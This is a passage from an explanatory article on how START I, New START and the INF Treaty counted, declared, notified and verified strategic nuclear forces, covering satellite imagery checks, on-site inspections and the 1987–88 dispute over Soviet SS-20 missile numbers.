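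START I's counting rule made a large difference for Russia's SS-N-18 submarine missile, listed in SALT II as the RSM-50. The Soviet Union had tested the missile with seven warheads, but START I attributed three to it. Russia's 96 SS-N-18s therefore counted as 288 of its 3,909 attributed warheads in January 2009. Counting seven per missile would have given 672.

### How 5,576 became 1,800

START I's successor, New START, entered into force on February 5, 2011, and Inside Defense (2011) published the figures both governments declared for that day. The United States declared 1,800 warheads, 3,776 (68 percent) fewer than just over two years earlier, mostly because the counting rules had changed.

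The effect is easiest to calculate for bombers. Under New START, every nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, including those with cruise missiles. The 216 American bombers of January 2009 counted as 1,062 warheads under START I and would have counted as 216 under the new rule. The rule change therefore accounts for 846 of the 3,776, with no weapons removed.

New START counted the warheads actually on missiles, so the calculation requires an estimate of how many there were before the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) concluded that New START's limit of 1,550 would require each country to cut several hundred warheads. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 900, the United States had between 1,850 and 2,450 warheads under the new rules before it made those cuts. The change of rules would then account for between 3,126 and 3,726 of the fall, or at least four-fifths of it,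 and real reductions for between 50 and 650. These figures are rough because "several hundred" is vague and the estimate may not exactly match the force of January 2009.

Because of the rules, the START I totals also did not reflect some earlier warhead removals. A side that had taken warheads off its missiles could lower its total only through the treaty's formal procedure, which covered only a few missile types and allowed a reduction of at most 1,250 warheads. Some of the warheads dropped from the American total in 2011 had probably been removed from their missiles years before.

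Launcher totals also changed meaning between START I and New START. START I counted 1,198 deployed American launchers and bombers in 2009, and New START counted 882 in 2011. But New START put empty launchers in a separate category, and the American total was 1,124 with these and other non-deployed launchers and bombers included. Russia had 814 deployed launchers and bombers under START I and 521 under New START, but 865 with the non-deployed ones included. Since 865 is higher than 814, the broader New START category probably included some launchers or bombers that the START I total had left out. The difference of 74 between the American totals of 1,198 and 1,124 is therefore not a reliable count of how many the United States scrapped.

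## How were the START I declarations kept current?

When START I entered into force in December 1994, the figures in its data base were more than four years old. The Soviet Union had since broken up, leaving the treaty with five parties: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

START I required each side to report most changes within five days. Without such updates, a list of weapons goes out of date even if the totals stay the same. When a crew moves a missile from a depot to a base, the entries for both places become wrong, and an analyst who finds an extra missile at the base cannot tell whether it is a violation or a recent delivery. Under SALT II, about 20 Soviet silo conversions could have gone unreported between sessions. The five-day rule would have cut that number to about one.

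The two sides kept their declarations current through notifications, under rules in the treaty's Notification Protocol. The US State Department's text, *Protocol on Notifications*, has ten sections, on subjects such as movements, flight tests and the destruction of weapons. According to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, an official American commentary, the notifications were meant to help each side understand what its satellites detected and prepare for inspections.

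### The deadlines

| Event | What the owner had to report, and when |
|---|---|
| The treaty enters into force | All data in the memorandum, within 30 days |
| A six-month period ends | All data again, within 30 days |
| Declared data change | The change, within five days |
| A non-deployed missile completes a journey | The journey, within 48 hours of arrival |
| A deployed mobile launcher relocates | The plan, at least 24 hours before departure, and the arrival, within 48 hours |
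| A new facility opens | Its name, function and location, at least 30 days ahead |
| A new missile factory starts production | Its location and product, at least 90 days before the first missile leaves |
| Work starts on a new silo | Its location and missile type, within five days of the start of excavation |
| The owner plans to destroy a mobile missile | The plan, at least 30 days before work starts |

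Each six-month update repeated the whole data base, although a side could state that nothing had changed in Annexes D to I, which covered matters such as technical data and museum displays. The first six-month period began on January 1, 1995, and the treaty expired on December 5, 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*, so 29 updates were due. The US State Department took its public totals for January 2009 from one of them.

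Each update let the other side check the previous six months of messages by simple arithmetic. Suppose a base had 36 missiles in January, and messages over the next six months reported three arrivals and one departure. The July update should then list 38. If it listed 39, an analyst could tell without a satellite photograph that either a message was missing or one of the figures was wrong.

START I's silo rule addressed surprises like the one new Soviet silos had caused in 1973. A government had to report a new silo's coordinates and intended missile type within days of breaking ground. The silo began to count toward the limits when workers had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first, so a government could not keep it out of the count by leaving it unfinished.

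The longer notice for missile factories gave the other side time to prepare to station monitors at the gates, if the treaty allowed it. By February 1, each side also had to send a forecast of how many deployed weapons of each type it would have at the end of the year. The forecast was not binding, but a side that expected to exceed it had to give 30 days' notice.

Some movements were reported late or not at all. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a non-deployed missile could spend up to 30 days in transit, and its owner had another 48 hours to report its arrival, so the other side might not learn of the journey for 32 days. Road-mobile launchers could leave their garages for routine movements without any notification, as long as they stayed inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Mississippi. This was probably because mobile launchers survive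 an attack by being hard to find, and regular reports of their positions would have made them easy targets.

### The channel

The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in September 1987 to set up. The American center was in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defense. The centers exchanged their first message on March 22, 1988, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Staff at the American center worked around the clock, translating incoming messages and passing them to the agencies that needed them. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that operators were still testing the line every two hours in 2023.

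Article VIII of the treaty gave the receiving center one hour to acknowledge each message. This made it hard for an owner to falsely claim to have sent a notice, or for the other side to deny receiving one.

The two sides used standard forms for notifications. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists them by number, such as Format 153 for a change to the boundary of a facility. Both sides also numbered each message, so a correction could cite the message it replaced. For example, if the plan for a relocation changed, the owner had to send the new details and the number of the original message at least 12 hours before the scheduled date.

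START I required times to be given in Greenwich Mean Time, and it defined a date as the 24 hours of the local day, converted to Greenwich time. Without this rule, an arrival in the Russian Far East could have appeared to fall on a different day from the one recorded for a photograph.

### One missile, from factory to destruction

Mobile ICBMs needed the closest tracking because a hidden one could be launched without a silo that satellites could count. The treaty set no overall limit on spare missiles for silos and submarines, but it allowed each side only 250 non-deployed mobile ICBMs. Each mobile ICBM therefore had a unique identifier, a production number of letters and digits that the owner applied and could not reuse.

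The Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile missile, was carried in and fired from a launch canister. Each SS-25 that left the factory after the treaty was signed had to have identifiers on both its canister and its first stage, and the pairing was permanent. Inspectors could compare the two only when the missile was out of its canister, as it might be during destruction. Older missiles needed a number only on the canister. Soviet negotiators said that they were not certain of the first-stage numbers, and that opening every canister to read them would be an unacceptable burden.

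The table follows an imaginary SS-25 numbered K-1047. The dates are invented, but the deadlines come from the protocol.

| Date | Event | Message | What would expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | K-1047 leaves the factory | An escort gives the number to monitors at the gate beforehand, and a data-change message follows by March 6 | The monitors read a different number, or count more missiles than the messages report |
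| March 12 | It reaches a missile base by rail | A transit message by March 14 gives the number, both sites, both dates and the mode of transport | The departure date differs from the monitors' record, or inspectors find the missile somewhere else |
| April 10 | A crew loads it onto a launcher, which joins the deployed force | A data-change message by April 15 | The July update does not include the change, or inspectors find K-1047 still in storage |
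| September 10–22 | The launcher carries it to a second base | A message by September 9 gives the plan, and one by September 24 gives the number and the launcher's positions on the way | The number belongs to a missile that was not at the first base, or a satellite photographs the launcher far from a reported position |
| May 2, years later | The owner decides to destroy it | A message at least 30 days before work starts gives the number and the place | The owner has already reported K-1047 destroyed |
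| May 20 | It reaches the destruction site | A data-change message reports its removal from the deployed force, and a transit message follows by May 22 | The base's deployed total does not fall |
| June 5 | Workers destroy it while inspectors watch | A data-change message by June 10 | The inspectors read a different number, or K-1047 later turns up elsewhere |

For the September journey, the owner had to report at least one position for every four days the launcher travelled outside a deployment area. It reported these positions only after the launcher had arrived, so they were useful for checking old photographs but not for following the launcher as it moved.

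A false entry was hard to maintain because other entries had to agree with it. Suppose the owner wanted to keep missile K-1047 but report it destroyed. Inspectors would read the number and measure the missile before watching its destruction, so the owner would have to destroy another missile, or a convincing copy, with K-1047's number on it. The owner would then have to leave the real K-1047 off every later list and hide it from inspectors permanently.

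The system had two weaknesses. The owner applied the numbers, so it could have put the same one on two missiles. Inspectors could have caught this only by reading the number on both missiles, at places too far apart for a single missile to have traveled between them in time. The owner could also have built a missile in a secret factory and never declared it. That missile would not appear in any message, and the totals would still add up. The list would help only if someone found the missile and looked up its number.

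### When the messages could stop

In a crisis, either side could declare an "operational dispersal" and scatter its mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. The treaty did not limit how often a side could do this or for how long. The dispersing side had to announce the dispersal and give its reasons within 18 hours of the start. During the dispersal, it could suspend most notifications and block inspections, but it still had to report missile flight tests.

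Once the dispersal was over, the owner had three days to update the record. It could send every message it had withheld, or a complete new set of data with reports on any journeys still under way. The new data would correct the totals without showing what had happened during the dispersal. They might not show which missile was where, because the memorandum's data categories did not include unique identifiers. K-1047 could have changed bases during the dispersal, and the other side might not have found out until a later message or inspection.

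### How many messages, and which errors?

According to the US State Department, START I "caused a dramatic increase" in traffic, but the department's history of the American center gives no total for the treaty. Gottemoeller and Zhukov give yearly counts from the center for New START, which add up to 12,892 notifications sent and received from 2017 to 2022, or about 2,150 a year. At that rate, START I would have generated roughly 32,000 over its 15 years, though the real number could have been quite different because the two treaties required different messages.

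An older figure gives a loose upper bound on the number of START I notifications in the treaty's early years. By its tenth anniversary in 1998, the American center had handled 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements, including 1,800 in 1988. START I had been in force for a little over three years, so if all the rest had concerned that treaty, they would have averaged about 4,000 a year.

The amount of paperwork led to some mistakes. By December 1995, Russian inspectors had noticed a Poseidon submarine missile at a museum in the Washington Navy Yard that was not on the American list of static displays. It was an inert mock-up that had been there since 1980, and the United States had "inadvertently omitted" it, according to the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995). The American delegation promised to add it in the next six-month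 update.

The mock-up had no military importance, but its omission shows what the updates could miss. The United States had apparently left it out of the original data, the new data at entry into force and the first six-month update. Adding up the messages would never have revealed this, because the mock-up had not moved and was missing from every total. The opposite mistake, declaring a training silo at Malmstrom that did not exist, was easier to find.

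### Settling questions about the data

Questions of this kind went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met whenever a party asked. Under Article XV, its job was to resolve compliance questions and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. The parties had to negotiate answers themselves because no outside judge could impose one. The commission could also change the Notification Protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect any party's substantive rights or obligations. One of its agreements gave the parties the option of reporting "no change" for some annexes.

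Its sessions in the mid-1990s dealt with many small discrepancies, and the remedy depended on the cause:

- **An unclear measurement.** The parties had to settle how to measure the height of the structures that housed Russia's rail-mobile missiles. Russia confirmed that the declared height should run to the highest point, and the two sides left inspectors and their escorts to work out the method on the spot.
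- **Missiles that looked alike.** The Minuteman II and Minuteman III had identical first stages, so inspectors could not tell which type they were counting. The United States put permanent decals on them, marked II or III.
- **An incomplete diagram.** Russia's site diagram for the rail-missile base at Bershet' left out some rail spurs. The United States dropped its questions on the understanding that Russia would not keep treaty-limited items there.
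- **A change that no rule covered.** The treaty did not limit museum pieces that had been on display before it was signed, but moving one could still cause confusion. In October 1996 the parties said they would report such moves voluntarily, in addition to updating the list.

Some of the published answers recorded only one side's position. When inspectors asked about a device at a submarine training facility in Kings Bay, Georgia, the United States replied that the device could not store or launch a missile and said it considered the issue resolved. This reply did not establish that Russia accepted the explanation.

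The parties could also leave a disagreement open if it had little practical effect. The United States had 26 first stages from the Minuteman I, an obsolete missile with the same first-stage dimensions as its successors. By May 1996 Russia had accepted that the Minuteman I belonged in the treaty's separate category for former types, but it still maintained that the 26 stages were Minuteman IIIs. The American delegation called this illogical but pointed out that it made no practical difference, because the treaty did not limit the number of non-deployed missiles of either type.

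## How did intelligence analysts check the declarations against imagery?

American analysts had their own count of Soviet weapons long before the Soviet Union declared any. When a declaration arrived, they could compare it with that count and investigate any differences. They could count silos well from satellite imagery but not stored missiles, so the treaties barred some ways of hiding weapons, and START I added on-site inspections and displays of weapons on request.

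### The count before the declarations

The count of Soviet ICBM sites began with CORONA, the first satellite program to return intelligence photographs. By September 1964, CORONA satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet ICBM complexes then existing, according to Smith in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a history of the agency's technical work. Analysts could then watch the known complexes for changes and search the rest of the country for new ones. A 1968 intelligence report stated that no new ICBM complex had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year. Such a claim to have found everything is believable for anything that needs as much excavation as a silo field.

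Analysts found it harder to establish what a missile could do. In 1961 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that Americans called the SS-8, and the intelligence agencies disagreed about its size for more than three years. By early 1963 they had two estimates of its warhead's weight, about 3,500 pounds and about 17,500 pounds. They had tracked the test flights and intercepted telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back as it flies, but the data seemed to fit both estimates. Three review meetings in 1963 moved most of the agencies toward the smaller figure. The Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency held out until the Soviet Union showed the missile in a parade in November 1964.

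In its October 1979 report, *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that American intelligence had overestimated the deployment of some Soviet weapons and underestimated that of others. The committee thought the estimates had improved since 1970, as had the satellites and the analysis.

By the mid-1970s analysts were tracking the removal of launchers as well as their construction. In 1976 the CIA counted the Soviet launchers that had been dismantled, plus another 49 at sites where dismantling was still under way. When the Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers in 1979, American analysts could compare that number with years of such records.

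### Matching a declaration to photographs

START I's site-by-site list let analysts check a declaration line by line, but much of the record of how they did so is still secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote a classified report of more than 160 pages on the subject and published its main findings in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992). The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also published only a summary of its secret study, *Verification Technologies* (1990). In 2012 the government released part of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), which concerned the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but withheld 178 pages. The public versions generally give levels of confidence but omit the error ranges.

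The treaty's data and the published findings suggest how analysts would have checked a declaration. Suppose it listed 46 missile silos and five launch control centers at one base as of January 1. An analyst would choose photographs taken close to that date and read the declaring country's notifications for any changes between the two dates. The analyst would then try to match each entry to a structure on the ground, using the coordinates, site diagram and dimensions in the memorandum.

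Suppose all 51 lines match structures in the imagery, but the imagery also shows one more silo-like structure, three kilometers from its nearest neighbor. It might be an old silo the owner has destroyed and reported, or a new one the owner has just begun to dig. If the messages do not explain it, the analyst can ask for more photographs and look for signs of use, such as fresh vehicle tracks or a security fence. The government can also raise the matter in the joint commission or, if the structure lies inside an inspection site, send inspectors to the base.

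The likely explanation and the best next step depended on the kind of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation to check first | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A recent move, or a submarine away from its home base | The owner's messages, a new photograph or an inspection |
| Type | Two missiles or launchers that look alike from above | Declared dimensions, or measurements by inspectors |
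| Location | Rounded coordinates, or two similar sites close together | A formal query about sites that look alike |
| Undeclared site | A structure with another purpose that resembles a missile site | More photographs, intercepted signals, human sources or a question to the owner |

Undeclared sites were the hardest to follow up, because most inspections covered declared facilities. START I allowed suspect-site inspections only to check that neither side was secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages. Each side had three suspect sites, according to *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*, a Los Alamos report (Thomson 1992). A government could request a "special access visit" anywhere else, but the other side could refuse or offer another way to resolve the concern.

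An unexplained mismatch was not automatically a violation. According to Smith, the intelligence agencies monitored activities, while verification was a political determination that took their findings into account. The Office of Technology Assessment lists the decisions to be made after monitoring: whether the activity complied with the treaty, how to respond if that was unclear, and how to respond to a confirmed violation. The CIA's 1976 dismantling count went through a similar process. Its cover note recommended sending copies to the Verification Panel of the National Security Council, which advised the president.

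Analysts also had to decide where to point the satellites next. In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended asking outside technical experts to invent ways the Soviet Union might cheat. The experts would know roughly as much about American intelligence methods as Soviet planners probably did. Analysts would then look for undeclared weapons by working out what early signs each scheme would produce and watching for them.

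### From silos to stored missiles

The committee's 1992 findings show how much American confidence varied from one kind of weapon to another.

| Weapon | What satellites could photograph | American judgment in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Fixed launchers and their construction | "Virtual certainty" about the number deployed |
| Submarine missiles | Submarines in port or under construction | "Virtual certainty" about the number deployed |
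| Heavy bombers | Aircraft on airfields | "Virtual certainty" about the number, less confidence about the weapons aboard |
| Road- and rail-mobile missiles | Garages and parking sites, and launchers in the open | Adequate monitoring of the number deployed |
| Stored mobile missiles | Storage buildings, but not their contents | "Questionable" overall ability to monitor |

The judgments about silos, submarines and bombers came with the condition "under current practices." If the Soviet Union had begun covering its submarines in port, for example, the count could have become less certain. The committee had attached a similar condition in 1979, when it found that analysts could monitor most of SALT II's counting rules with high or high-moderate confidence.

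Analysts could count missile submarines, even with some at sea, by adding up sightings over many months, because a submarine takes years to build and has to return to port for maintenance. Road-mobile launchers were harder to count because they are much smaller and can leave one garage and enter another between photographs. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) called rail-mobile launchers generally the hardest deployed systems to verify.

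The Director of Central Intelligence told senators in 1992 that his agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for total stored missiles. He thought some undeclared missiles might be in unidentified facilities, but judged that the Soviet Union had not run a large program to hide several hundred or more. If the Soviet Union had declared the full 250 non-deployed mobile ICBMs that START I allowed, a hidden stock of 200 would have put the real number 80 percent above the declared one without contradicting the director's judgment.

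American negotiators had tried to close this gap by asking for monitors at plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors and an accounting of every motor. The Soviet side resisted, and the United States dropped the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief American negotiator acknowledged that the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was making or storing extra mobile missiles at undeclared sites.

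Imagery also could not show how many warheads a missile carried. In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared that every deployed SS-N-18 submarine missile carried only three, and American intelligence could not tell whether this was true. START I allowed each side up to ten inspections a year to count the warheads on selected missiles, and the committee expected these inspections to show over time whether silo-based missiles carried too many.

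The committee's overall confidence in START I also rested partly on politics. It wrote that the same limits on monitoring would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the military risk low but declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter. The committee would have preferred them to set a threshold, ideally before the intelligence agencies worked out how Russia might cheat. Without a threshold, it was hard to say whether an uncertainty of 50 or 200 missiles was acceptable.

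In 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry said a START II violation would have to add many hundreds of warheads to be significant. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee preferred a lower threshold and worried more about extra missiles and bombers than about extra warheads. It also quoted a CIA official on the "steady erosion" since 1993 in the number of trained analysts working on Russian strategic forces. Fewer analysts would have had less time to explain mismatches, even if the satellites and declarations stayed as good as before.

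### Rules against hiding weapons

SALT II kept the 1972 bans on interference and "deliberate concealment." The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that the second ban left room for lesser measures that could still impede monitoring, and that the treaty did not specify which collection systems counted as national technical means. The committee expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment practices, but still thought the rule was useful because without it the Soviet Union could have hidden its forces without restriction. American complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission had already had some effect under SALT I, after which Soviet concealment stopped expanding.

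Article IX of *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* repeated both prohibitions and specifically barred each side from hiding missiles, mobile launchers or the connection between them at test ranges. The ban helped analysts match each launcher to its missile before either appeared at a base.

The ban had two large exceptions. It did not apply to "cover or concealment practices" at ICBM bases and in the deployment areas of mobile missiles, or to shelters that protected weapons from the weather. START I thus explicitly allowed the kind of shelter that the Soviet Union had complained about in the 1970s. Deployment areas were presumably exempt because hiding mobile missiles from an attacker has military value.

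The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted in 1992 that the treaty defined neither "concealment measures" nor "concealment practices." A camouflage net over a launcher in a forest deployment area was probably legal. A new roof that hid activity across a whole missile base would have been harder to classify, since the owner could call it a weather shelter or an ordinary practice at a base.

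Other rules partly offset the exceptions. Neither side could have underground facilities that missile submarines could enter, or deployed silos outside declared silo bases. After a side closed a rail-missile base, it could keep railcars there only if their length, width or height differed visibly from those of missile railcars. Some bombers had to have features that satellites could see. A single photograph could sometimes show a violation of such rules, because analysts did not have to count anything or guess what was inside.

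### Destroying silos in view

The clearest use of satellites was to confirm the destruction of silos. START I gave neither side a right to inspect the destruction. According to the second part of the official American commentary, *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, inspection was unnecessary because satellites and other national technical means could monitor it.

The owner had to give notice 30 days before starting to dismantle a silo. Workers then moved the missile, its containers and the support equipment at least 1,000 meters away, so that analysts would not confuse dismantling with ordinary maintenance. The process officially began when workers opened, removed or destroyed the silo door, and they had 180 days to finish. They had to dig out the silo to a depth of at least eight meters or blow it up to a depth of at least six. Until then, the silo still counted as holding a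 deployed missile.

The silo had to stay visible throughout the work and for 90 days afterward. Workers could smooth the edges of the hole for safety but could not fill it with earth until the 90 days were over. Even if clouds covered the site for several weeks, analysts would probably get a clear photograph before workers could fill the hole.

The photograph confirmed only the loss of the launcher. The treaty did not require the owner to destroy a missile for each silo it destroyed, so the missile could be stored with others that satellites could not count.

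Mobile launchers needed closer supervision, so inspectors watched their destruction. Workers had to destroy the mechanism that raised the missile and cut at least 0.78 meters off the vehicle's chassis. The negotiators banned reattaching the pieces because Soviet workers had welded sections back onto some launcher vehicles for the shorter-range SS-23 missile after destroying the launchers under an earlier treaty. From above, a repaired vehicle might have looked much like an uncut launcher.

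### Cooperative displays

START I also let each side ask the other to bring weapons into the open for satellites to count. A side could make seven requests a year and could not pick the same mobile-missile base, rail parking site or air base more than twice. Each request could cover only one type of weapon: road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile launchers or bombers.

The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it. If a request arrived at 6 a.m., the weapons had to be in view by 6 p.m. and stay there until midnight. The requesting side was sure of only six hours, so it had to plan around satellite passes, daylight and weather. If circumstances beyond the owner's control prevented the display, the owner had to say so, and the canceled request did not count against the limit of seven requests.

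A side could not request a display at a base it had chosen for inspection until the inspectors had left, and it could not choose a base for inspection until any display there had finished. After an operational dispersal, the side that had not dispersed its forces got up to two extra display requests within 30 days, which helped it check the mobile-missile and air bases again after a period with little information.

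An idealized example gives a sense of how much seven displays could reveal. Suppose one declared site in ten would show a mismatch if its owner had to display its weapons, and analysts choose sites at random. Each display then has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If the seven results are independent, the chance that all seven find nothing is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent. The chance of finding at least one mismatch is therefore:

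1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52, or 52 percent.

With 14 displays over two years, the chance rises to about 77 percent, as long as the mismatches remain. Analysts could improve these odds by choosing sites where other evidence had already raised doubts. But the owner had up to 12 hours to prepare. If the owner corrected or disguised half the mismatches in that time, each display would have a 5 percent chance of revealing one, and seven displays would have a combined chance of only about 30 percent.

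These figures apply only to declared bases, because a request had to name a base on the list. A full set of launchers at those bases would show, at most, that the owner had not moved some of them to a hidden garage for the day.

### What inspectors checked

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that each country collected most of its information with its own technical means and used data exchanges and inspections to confirm it. Inspectors could enter buildings, measure missiles and count objects that satellites could not see.

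Analysts began by checking all the declared facilities. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who directed the American inspection agency, compared this to establishing the balance in a checkbook. Both sides would state their balances, audit them, and then make spot checks as the numbers changed.

Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. The host then had nine hours to get them there. That was enough time to hide a few small objects, but moving several missiles out of a base would have meant putting them on a road or railway where a satellite might photograph them.

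Inspectors at the site checked the declared numbers and types. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* also allowed them to confirm that no other treaty items were present, such as two extra missiles at a base that declared 12. According to the State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*, few places inside the site diagram's boundary were exempt from inspection.

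The baseline inspections ran from March 1 to June 28, 1995. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) records that American teams carried out 73 in the former Soviet Union and teams from the other side carried out 36 in the United States. The first American inspection was at a bomber base in Priluki, Ukraine, and the first Russian one was at Malmstrom. All the inspections took place on time except one, which the United States and Russia postponed because the site was near the fighting in Chechnya. Govan had expected American teams to visit 65 locations, so some places may have needed more than one inspection.

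Those figures show that the two sides got access to nearly every site on schedule, but not how accurate the declarations were, because the official history does not report how many discrepancies the teams found. Some questions from inspections reached the joint commission, such as the one about the identical Minuteman first stages, which could hardly have arisen from satellite imagery.

After the baseline, each side could carry out up to 15 data update inspections a year to check later figures. A typical team had ten members and 24 hours at the site, which could be extended by eight hours. They identified missiles by their appearance and dimensions, counted them and reported the result, according to Thomson. Govan stressed that inspectors only documented what they saw, while their governments decided whether it broke the treaty.

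Fifteen inspections could not cover every site each year. If all 65 locations were eligible and inspectors chose 15 different ones at random, a site with a false entry would have about a 23 percent chance of a visit that year. Over three years, with a new random choice each year, the chance would be about 54 percent. In practice, analysts could use photographs and notifications to direct inspectors to sites where the figures looked doubtful. The inspectors' counts could also help analysts interpret photographs. If a team found eight missiles in a building, analysts would have a better idea of how many might fit in a similar one elsewhere.

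For mobile missiles, monitors also watched factory gates. On January 12, 1995, American teams began START I monitoring at Votkinsk in Russia, which built the SS-25, and at Pavlohrad in Ukraine, which had built the SS-24. Ukraine argued that production at Pavlohrad had ended in 1992 and that the monitoring should stop by May 31, 1995. The United States disagreed about what the treaty required, but President Bill Clinton agreed to withdraw the monitors by that date in return for concessions, including periodic suspect-site inspections at the plant.

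American monitors had already been at the Votkinsk missile plant since July 1988 under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They could count only the missiles that left the plant after monitoring began. For missiles that had left earlier, analysts had to rely on the Soviet figures, whatever earlier intelligence they had, and the stocks that inspectors found at declared sites.

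## What happened when a declaration and an intelligence estimate disagreed?

The fullest public record of such a disagreement concerns the SS-20, a Soviet three-warhead missile fired from mobile launchers that traveled by road. In late 1987 the Soviet Union declared about 650 of these missiles. American agencies' estimates ranged from 550 to 1,200, and some analysts estimated as many as 2,250.

The SS-20 fell under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) describes the treaty's memorandum of understanding as establishing a data base. There, each side listed its missiles, launchers and support equipment, and the sites that held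 them (128 Soviet and 30 American).

The dispute is relevant to START I because the SS-20 and the larger SS-25 posed the same monitoring problem. Satellites could count their launchers but not the spare missiles in storage.

### How the agencies reached their numbers

A CIA file from February 1988 includes press clippings that report the estimates. Most of the figures come from Peter Samuel of the New York City Tribune, who relied partly on unnamed officials. The Christian Science Monitor separately reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had produced a higher estimate than the CIA's.

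The last column of the table divides each figure by 441, the number of launchers in the Pentagon's published count.

| Source | SS-20 missiles | Missiles per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550–600 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 | 1.5 |
| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 | 1.6 |
| Draft national estimate, early 1988 | 950 | 2.2 |
| DIA | 1,000–1,200 | 2.3–2.7 |
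| Highest figure from other analysts | 2,250 | 5.1 |

The high estimates were based on the number of launchers. Crews could reload an SS-20 launcher after firing, and the Pentagon had long assumed that each launcher had at least one spare missile. That gave 800 to 900 missiles in the field, and another 200 to 300 in storage brought the total to between 1,000 and 1,200. The figure of 2,250 was based on two separate indications that the Soviet Union had five missiles for every launcher.

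This method was very sensitive to the assumed ratio. Assuming one more spare per launcher added 441 missiles to the estimate, about two-thirds of the number the Soviets declared. The draft national estimate of 950 was a compromise that more than half the analysts in the working group could accept.

The CIA's method is harder to reconstruct because the government withheld several pages when it released *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a briefing file for the agency's director. The file's title suggests that analysts tried to work out how many missiles the factory had made.

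Even the launcher count was uncertain. Reason's *Trust But Verify* objected that the Pentagon published exact figures, 441 launchers and 1,323 warheads, without a range of uncertainty. The warhead figure was three times the launcher figure, so it left out any spares. In 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Trick Suspected*, the Pentagon reached 441 by continuing to count SS-20s that had disappeared from known bases. This choice mattered politically because the Dutch government had said it would accept 48 American cruise missiles only if the Soviet force stood above 378 that November.

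The declaration embarrassed the CIA and the State Department, whose estimates had been too low. Both then raised their estimates to 700. They may have had good reasons, but an estimate that analysts revise toward a declaration is no longer an independent check on it.

The DIA came under pressure to lower its estimate too. In late January 1988, according to Samuel's sources, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the agency's director, General Leonard Perroots, to do so. One source said others warned Perroots he could be blamed for endangering the treaty. Perroots refused to lower it on the grounds that no new intelligence had cast doubt on it.

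Political interference with this kind of intelligence had some precedent. In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that officials had for a time withheld evidence of possible SALT I violations from colleagues who needed it. By 1992 the committee was more satisfied, and praised the national estimate on START I for its open discussion of where the agencies disagreed.

### The case for a hidden force

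Senator Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, accused the Soviet Union of concealing between 165 and 300 SS-20s. The upper figure is the difference between the draft national estimate and the declaration.

Critics pointed out that a crew could put an SS-20 under almost any roof, while inspectors could visit only places on the Soviet list. The United States had originally wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere," but its own military and intelligence officials did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right. In November 1987 a White House aide proposed as a compromise that each side keep a secret list of places closed to inspectors. He gave a Froot Loops cereal factory as an example of a place that would be open. The Soviet negotiators dismissed the idea.

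The Soviet Union could have hidden SS-20s among its SS-25s. The two missiles had very similar first stages, and both were assembled at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union had also converted two SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American intelligence had lost track of 36 SS-20s it thought were at those bases. The treaty partly addressed this risk. For three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union six times a year to open the garages at an SS-25 base to satellite view. Inspectors at Votkinsk could look inside eight missile canisters a year, whereas Soviet negotiators had first offered one canister in 30.

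The worry extended beyond opponents of the treaty. In January 1987, Gates forwarded a paper on a possible ban on all ballistic missiles (*Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President’s Assistant*). According to the paper, Soviet planners could be expected to weigh, among other things, their ability to keep or create a covert missile force.

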